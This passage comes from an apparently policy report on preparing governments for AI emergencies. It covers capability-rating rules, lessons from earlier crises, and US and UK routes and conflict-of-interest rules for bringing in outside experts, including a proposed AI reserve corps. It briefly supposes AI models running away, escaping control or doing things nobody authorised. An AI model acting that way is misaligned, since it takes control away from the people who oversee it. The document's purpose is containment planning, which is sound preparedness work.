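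This was meant to avoid a mistake in earlier American planning, when 12 of 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The team ended up with just under 30 scenarios.

They then listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". For every scenario, a rater first judges whether the scenario creates a need for a capability, whether a competent government could put it together in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

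Governments can turn the ratings into priorities by choosing a rule. The pilot counted how many scenarios satisfied each of five:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it is... |
|---|---|
| No regret | needed, at least partly effective, and without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | highly effective, and without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | at least partly effective, at no cost beyond money and effort |
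| No substitute | at least partly effective, and the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | the same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

For example, cutting off computing power might stop a runaway model, but if it also did lasting damage to hospitals, it would fail the first three rules, though it might pass the last two.

Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules, so governments could start on coordination before agreeing how much risk to accept. The exception was the "decisive only" rule. Good coordination helped in almost every scenario, but mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of them (about one). Containing a model already in use, which requires someone with access to it, was decisive in 32% (about nine).

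The pilot also estimated the gap between needs and what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats.

All these figures are tentative because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The team also preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted a combination, which partly explains its finding that a loss-of-control crisis could need 12 capabilities at once. Its conclusion that a single missing capability would defeat the whole response depends on the raters' judgement that nothing else could substitute for it. The raters also assumed a generally competent government and did not check which capabilities any real government has.

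Even so, the method would be worth repeating with a larger panel. The National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 of the government's emergency capabilities in 2026, would be a suitable way for Britain to do this. Panel members from developers would know most about containing models, but they might underrate measures expensive for their employers, so each rating should have at least one independent rater.

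### Three earlier crises compared

Chatham House used desk research and interviews to compare the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. It calls them interventionist, networked and improvised. It attributes their different results to four factors: how leaders described the crisis, whether someone had legitimate authority to act, whether institutions existed to carry out decisions, and whether the main players wanted the same thing.

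During the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already existed, people broadly understood how the crisis spread, and every major economy was suffering. During WannaCry, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate despite being new because others respected its technical skill, and informal links between officials and companies probably made the response faster. The international response to COVID-19 was the worst of the three. Governments disputed where the virus came from, experts became politically controversial, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

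Mengesha and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that response networks were built during the crises rather than before them, and want governments to check their networks now. Chatham House puts more weight on institutions that already existed, and concludes that crises speed up the use of existing arrangements but rarely create new ones. Both can be true, since the New York Fed existed long before 2008 but hired many of its outside experts during the panic. Similarly, Britain had SAGE's procedures in 2020 but had to choose its scientists.

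The comparison is less useful as a guide to the first 48 hours. Chatham House mainly wanted to know which crises lead to lasting international rules, and a response can save many lives without producing a treaty. Chatham House also chose the three cases because they differed, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered most.

Its warning about disputed facts applies directly, however. In June 2026 Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about what a weakness in Fable 5 meant, and no institution trusted by both sides and the public settled the matter. Chatham House suggests that AI safety institutes, intelligence agencies and independent experts in allied countries build links so they can quickly agree on a basic account of what happened. It also recommends exercises in which officials practise explaining a crisis to the public. These would test whether the officials understood their advisers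 well enough to do so.

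## Legal routes for bringing outside experts in, and their conflict rules

Exercises can show a government which experts it lacks. To bring them in, the government must appoint them or hire them under contract, often give them security clearances, and rule on their conflicts of interest. In the United States, each of these steps can take months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concluded that existing routes could in principle supply outside experts, but not at the speed and scale an AI emergency would require.

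### The American routes

Federal agencies have three main ways to appoint outsiders without an ordinary competition. They can also hire contractors.

| Route | Who is eligible | Usual speed | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, federally funded research centres and certified non-profits | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Most work, including leading projects, but not supervising federal employees |
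| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including developers' staff | Potentially quick, but internal reviews cause delays | Advise or lead a project, but not do the agency's regular work or make final policy decisions |
| Schedule A appointment for a critical need | Anyone | Weeks or months, perhaps days in a crisis | Most work, including the agency's regular work, for up to 60 days a year |
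| Contract agreed in advance | The contractor's staff | Weeks for an order, after months of setting up | Advise and carry out technical work, but not exercise the government's discretion |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, outside organizations can lend staff to the government, and the lender may keep paying their salaries. This would suit university researchers and staff at evaluators such as METR. For-profit companies cannot take part, which excludes nearly all developers' staff. The lender can also end the loan at any time, so a university might recall its expert when the government needed them. An agency could avoid most of the usual delay by signing agreements beforehand that let it call people in as needed.

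Developers' staff can take expert and consultant appointments. The government can pay them at a rate of up to about $163,000 a year (in 2025), or they can decline the pay and keep their normal salary. But appointees are barred from doing an agency's regular work, so if CAISI already employs people to test models, its lawyers might object to appointing another tester this way, even if the centre needed ten more.

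Schedule A is a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. The most useful one for an emergency allows 30-day appointments for any "critical hiring need," with one 30-day extension. The Office of Personnel Management could add an exception for AI emergencies without waiting for Congress.

People appointed by any of these routes may also have the legal status of special government employee. The Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes* reproduces the definition, which covers people who serve for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. The main advantage of the status is that they can usually keep their outside salary while the government also pays them. According to a Justice Department summary, most ethics rules still apply to them, though sometimes less strictly.

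Many experts would need a security clearance too. Secret clearances usually take several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, partly because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict people who hold one so heavily that they can do little useful work. Some agencies barely tolerate past drug use, while others overlook it after a few years.

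The executive order on classified information has an emergency exception that allows an agency head to disclose it to someone without a clearance when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This could get a single engineer into a briefing, but it would be a poor way to staff a team, because officials must disclose as little as possible and would know little about the people they were telling.

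### The criminal conflict-of-interest statute

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees, including special government employees, to work on matters that affect their own finances. The Office of Government Ethics explains in its guidance on outside jobs that the ban applies when someone participates "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, knowing that it will have a direct and predictable financial effect. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count as the employee's own. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the violation is wilful.

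An order to withdraw one company's model would clearly be a particular matter. Giving advice counts as participation, so the statute applies to technical advisers as well as decision-makers. It could also cover an engineer on loan from a rival, if the order would predictably benefit that rival. General training usually falls outside the statute, so people with conflicts could still take part in most exercises.

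An agency can waive the ban for someone who has fully disclosed the interest. To grant the ordinary waiver, the official who appoints them must find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect their integrity. An engineer whose savings were mostly shares in the affected developer would struggle to meet this test, even if the government badly needed their help.

The test is easier to meet for special government employees on formal advisory committees. Under *18 USC 208* (OpenJurist), the official certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The federal regulation, *5 C.F.R. Subpart C* (Chan Robles), lets agencies grant this waiver even to people they are still considering for a committee. A government that wanted developers' staff as advisers could therefore form a committee and draft most of the waivers before an incident.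 Doing this overnight would be hard, because such committees need a charter and a balanced membership.

The simplest remedy for a conflict is to sell the shares, but few people would do that for two weeks' work. They would give up future gains and might owe tax on past ones. Regular federal employees who sell to remove a conflict can apply to defer the tax, but special government employees cannot. Staff at many developers also hold unvested shares, which they will receive only if they stay with the company for a set period. They cannot sell these shares, which can create a conflict as soon as the company grants them.

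Some restrictions continue after the job ends. Former employees may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case they worked on, such as one company's incident. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year. OpenJurist's *18 USC 207* exempts special government employees from this ban if they served fewer than 60 days in their final year, so an engineer who helped for a weekend could soon deal with the agency about other matters.

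### Contractors and the people who supervise them

Section 208 applies to government employees but generally not to contractors, which is how Slaoui could keep his GSK shares. The conflict rules for contractors are mostly meant to stop companies from gaining an unfair advantage in bidding for later contracts. That advantage is a minor concern when a developer is advising on what happens to its own model. An agency would need to write stronger terms into the contract, including disclosure of shareholdings and a ban on trading.

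Contractors may not perform "inherently governmental" functions, which involve exercising discretion on the government's behalf. They may diagnose a fault, set out the options and carry out a shutdown that an official has ordered, but they may not direct federal employees or decide whether to order the shutdown.

This distinction means little if the official signs whatever the contractor recommends. Federal guidance therefore requires agencies to have enough skilled staff of their own to evaluate a contractor's work and develop alternatives, and to set up a process beforehand for reviewing the contractor's judgements. In an AI incident, this would take at least one official who could read the logs, rerun an important test and notice if the contractor had left out an option. The official need not know the model as well as the contractor does, but someone with these skills would have to be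 on duty at all hours. CAISI could supervise only a few contractors this way.

Contracts can be quick if agencies prepare them in advance. Agencies may skip open competition in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency", and some existing contracts let them redirect staff to a crisis. They can also agree terms with several suppliers and order work later, but even then an order typically takes weeks. A retainer would be better for the first hours of an incident, with experts who already have clearances and building passes and who bill only for the time they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) similarly arranges many of its contracts before disasters.

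### An engineer wanted within 48 hours

Suppose that on a Friday evening the government wants a particular engineer by Sunday evening. She is a US citizen with no security clearance, and she works for the affected developer and has $2 million of unvested shares in it. If withdrawing the model cut the company's value by a tenth, she would lose $200,000. At the top consultant rate, the government would pay her about $1,250 for two eight-hour days.

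An agency cannot bring her in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, however far ahead it plans, because her employer is a company. If she worked for METR, the agency could bring her in at once under an agreement signed months earlier.

She could serve as an expert or consultant by Sunday if the agency had already appointed her on an as-needed basis and reviewed her duties. A critical-need appointment under Schedule A involves fewer steps and might just be possible over a weekend if the job description were ready and human resources staff were available. In either case, she would need a clearance for any classified work unless the agency head used the emergency exception.

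Special government employee status would let the expert keep her salary, but section 208 would still bar her from advising on the withdrawal, and her shares are probably too valuable for the ordinary waiver. If she already sat on an advisory committee, the agency could weigh its need for her against the conflict, and an ethics lawyer could have prepared most of the paperwork in advance.

A contract with the developer would avoid the statute. But the company would need to sign it before the incident, or its lawyers might spend days negotiating over liability and trade secrets. The agency would also need its own expert to question the developer's.

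The quickest solution is probably not to hire her at all. She could stay at the developer, answer officials' questions by phone and cut off the model when her employer received an order. None of this requires a federal appointment, and she would need a clearance only if officials wanted to show her secrets. They would still have to arrange some things beforehand:

- a direct number for her and for a colleague who could replace her
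- an agreement on which logs and test results the company would hand over
- a named official with authority to issue the order
- an independent expert to check her answers

But she would still take instructions from her manager, and the company's lawyers might be listening, so she might not say everything she suspected about the cause.

### A national AI reserve corps

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends a national AI reserve corps of experts from companies, universities, non-profits and research centres who would already have security clearances when a crisis began. Members would keep their normal jobs, train with federal agencies perhaps twice a year, and serve as special government employees when called up. The training matters because civilians from different organisations may never have worked together and may not know who can give them orders.

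Several agencies could host the corps. The White House has prestige and quick access to decision-makers, but a new president might abolish the corps. The Department of Energy has the national laboratories and long experience of working with scientists, though emergency response is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security has experience with emergencies and CISA's contacts, but some researchers at AI developers said they would be less willing to work for it. NIST, CAISI's parent, understands the technology best but has the least spare capacity. The Department of Energy looks like the best home, provided CISA helps run the exercises.

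The first year would cost a little over $5 million before travel and equipment, about a third of CAISI's 2026 funding. Paying 200 members the top consultant rate for six days of training a year would cost about $750,000. First-time Top Secret clearances, at $5,000 or more each, would add at least $1 million. Ten permanent staff at $350,000 each, the figure IFP uses for CAISI, would add $3.5 million.

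Employers might still refuse to release members during a crisis. Congress could give members a right to return to their jobs, as it did for FEMA's reservists in 2022. This would protect them from dismissal, but employers could still make clear that they disapproved.

Conflicts of interest are a harder problem. If five developers each supplied 20 of the 200 members, then in an incident at one of them, its 20 employees would need a waiver to advise on withdrawing its model. The other 80 would work for its competitors. The corps would need enough people from universities, laboratories and non-profits to advise without any of these 100 members. It should also include some people who used to work for developers and no longer hold shares in them.

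A reserve could also become an excuse to neglect permanent staff. Reservists would arrive only after somebody had recognised the emergency and decided to call them, and officials would still have to judge their advice. Even so, the proposal seems worthwhile, because clearances and ethics reviews are the slowest steps and a reserve would complete many of them in advance.

### What changed in 2026

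The Trump administration adopted part of the idea. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" to set up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. It set no deadline for the reserve to be ready.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* objects that the reserve has no money of its own and no legal basis that would survive a change of administration. This criticism is fair, since experts may hesitate to spend months getting a clearance for a body that could soon disappear. The group wants Congress to create a reserve of cleared experts through the annual defence bill.

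The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but its published text does not assign that work to anyone. The definition focuses on malfunctions, attacks and lost data, so it may not cover a working model that does something nobody authorised. A classified annex might go further.

Another provision could complicate containment. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a military system during a dispute. But a developer that discovered a dangerous fault would have to find an official who could approve a shutdown, so agencies should name one for every such system.

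The administration launched its larger recruitment effort, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported that some recruits would be on leave from private companies, which raised questions about conflicts of interest. The Office of Personnel Management said companies would nominate employees for temporary service, in a release on new partners including Scale AI and Cognition AI. Its director, Scott Kupor, said managers from companies would be full-time government employees under the ethics rules, according to FedScoop.

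Kupor spoke of people working on these programmes for two years, so the Tech Force would mainly add to the government's standing staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* predicts quick hiring but slow security clearances, and recommends interim clearances. The America First Policy Institute proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve and a new hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts". Both proposals would be more useful in an emergency than two-year posts.

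Congress has considered smaller changes. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in February, would extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to the unofficial summary on congress.wiki. House drafts of the defence bill would bring Tech Force members into the Pentagon and require staff in important purchasing jobs to prove they understand AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The purchasing rule could help agencies supervise contractors. None of these proposals appears to open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies or relax section 208.

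The government may have other, unpublished arrangements. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may be justified for technical details, but other agencies could not rely on help they did not know about.

### Secondees, retainers, rivals and legal orders

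Secondees, like those in Britain's Industry 100 scheme, are most useful before an incident. A secondee from a developer should stay out of incidents involving that developer or a close competitor.

Experts on retainer can start within hours and need not work for a developer. Their conflicts of interest depend on who else pays them. A response firm that earns most of its income from AI companies might avoid offending those companies, so governments should ask for a client list before signing a contract and update it regularly.

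A panel of experts from rival developers could judge whether a model's behaviour was unusual and whether a proposed repair was realistic. It should draw on at least two rivals, and its members would answer in writing before seeing each other's views. The affected developer would reasonably worry about its trade secrets, so the panel might receive test results and selected logs instead of full access. Section 208 would apply to members the government appointed as special government employees, which is another reason to set the panel up as an advisory committee.

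Governments can use legal orders to obtain records and force shutdowns, which outside advisers cannot do. American investigators can use subpoenas and search warrants if they suspect a crime. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government contracts first and lets officials demand some information, though Congress has to renew most of it periodically. Neither power was designed to make a developer explain a model overnight.

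A company can also fight an order. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and about six weeks later the government dropped the case because an outside party had found another way to unlock the phone. A developer might cooperate much faster if lives were at risk, but officials should still have draft orders ready and know which court or minister could approve them.

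Compulsion works best for specific actions, such as preserving a log, handing over a list of machines or cutting off an account. It works poorly for getting expert judgement, because a court can make an engineer answer a question, but officials may not know which question to ask. They will usually need both an order for the evidence and an independent adviser to interpret it.

### British and European equivalents

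British departments can appoint people for limited periods without open competition and take secondees from companies. Ministers can also appoint someone directly to a short-term role, as Johnson did with Bingham. Routine British security clearance usually takes weeks, and the highest level takes months. Britain has no close equivalent of section 208, so departments manage most conflicts through declarations, contracts and the civil service code. This makes it easier to use a conflicted expert at short notice, but also increases the risk of doing so without enough care.

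The European Commission can engage special advisers, who keep their outside jobs and must declare their interests. It also borrows experts, mostly from national administrations. For cyber incidents, the EU has a reserve of private response firms under contract, which member states can call on in a serious attack. A similar reserve could work for AI incidents, but its firms would need to understand how AI models behave as well as how networks behave.

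### Which conflicts each job can tolerate

A government can tolerate greater conflicts of interest in people whose work others can easily check, and in people it cannot replace. Operators often fit both descriptions, but decision-makers fit neither, because their judgement is hard to check and a deputy can usually sign an order in their place.

An operator may therefore own shares in the affected developer, even if they are valuable. She should act on a written order while an official watches and the system records her commands. The cloud provider can confirm separately that the machines have stopped. Personal blame is a more serious conflict than share ownership, so an engineer who approved the faulty release should not have sole control of the logs, and nobody should certify their own shutdown as complete.

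Technical advisers need more detailed conflict rules. Someone with a large stake in the affected developer can explain how the model works, which tools it had and how a shutdown command reaches it, but should not recommend whether to withdraw the model or say when the danger has passed. A former employee with no remaining shares or an academic with a small grant from the developer could do both, if officials knew about the tie and also heard from someone without one. Staff of rival developers can advise on technical questions if several take part, but should leave before any discussion of penalties or of how long the model should stay offline.

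If the only available adviser has a serious conflict of interest, officials may still have to use them. Officials could then choose a short, reversible suspension and use the time to find someone independent. The conflict waiver should cover particular questions and expire within days.

Decision-makers should not own shares in the affected developer or its competitors, or be negotiating for a job with any of them. It is reasonable to make decision-makers sell such shares before an incident because they hold office for longer. Past employment is more tolerable, provided that government lawyers settle the conditions of any waiver in advance, which they failed to do for Paulson. Each decision-maker also needs a deputy who has the same legal authority and whose interests an ethics lawyer has already checked.
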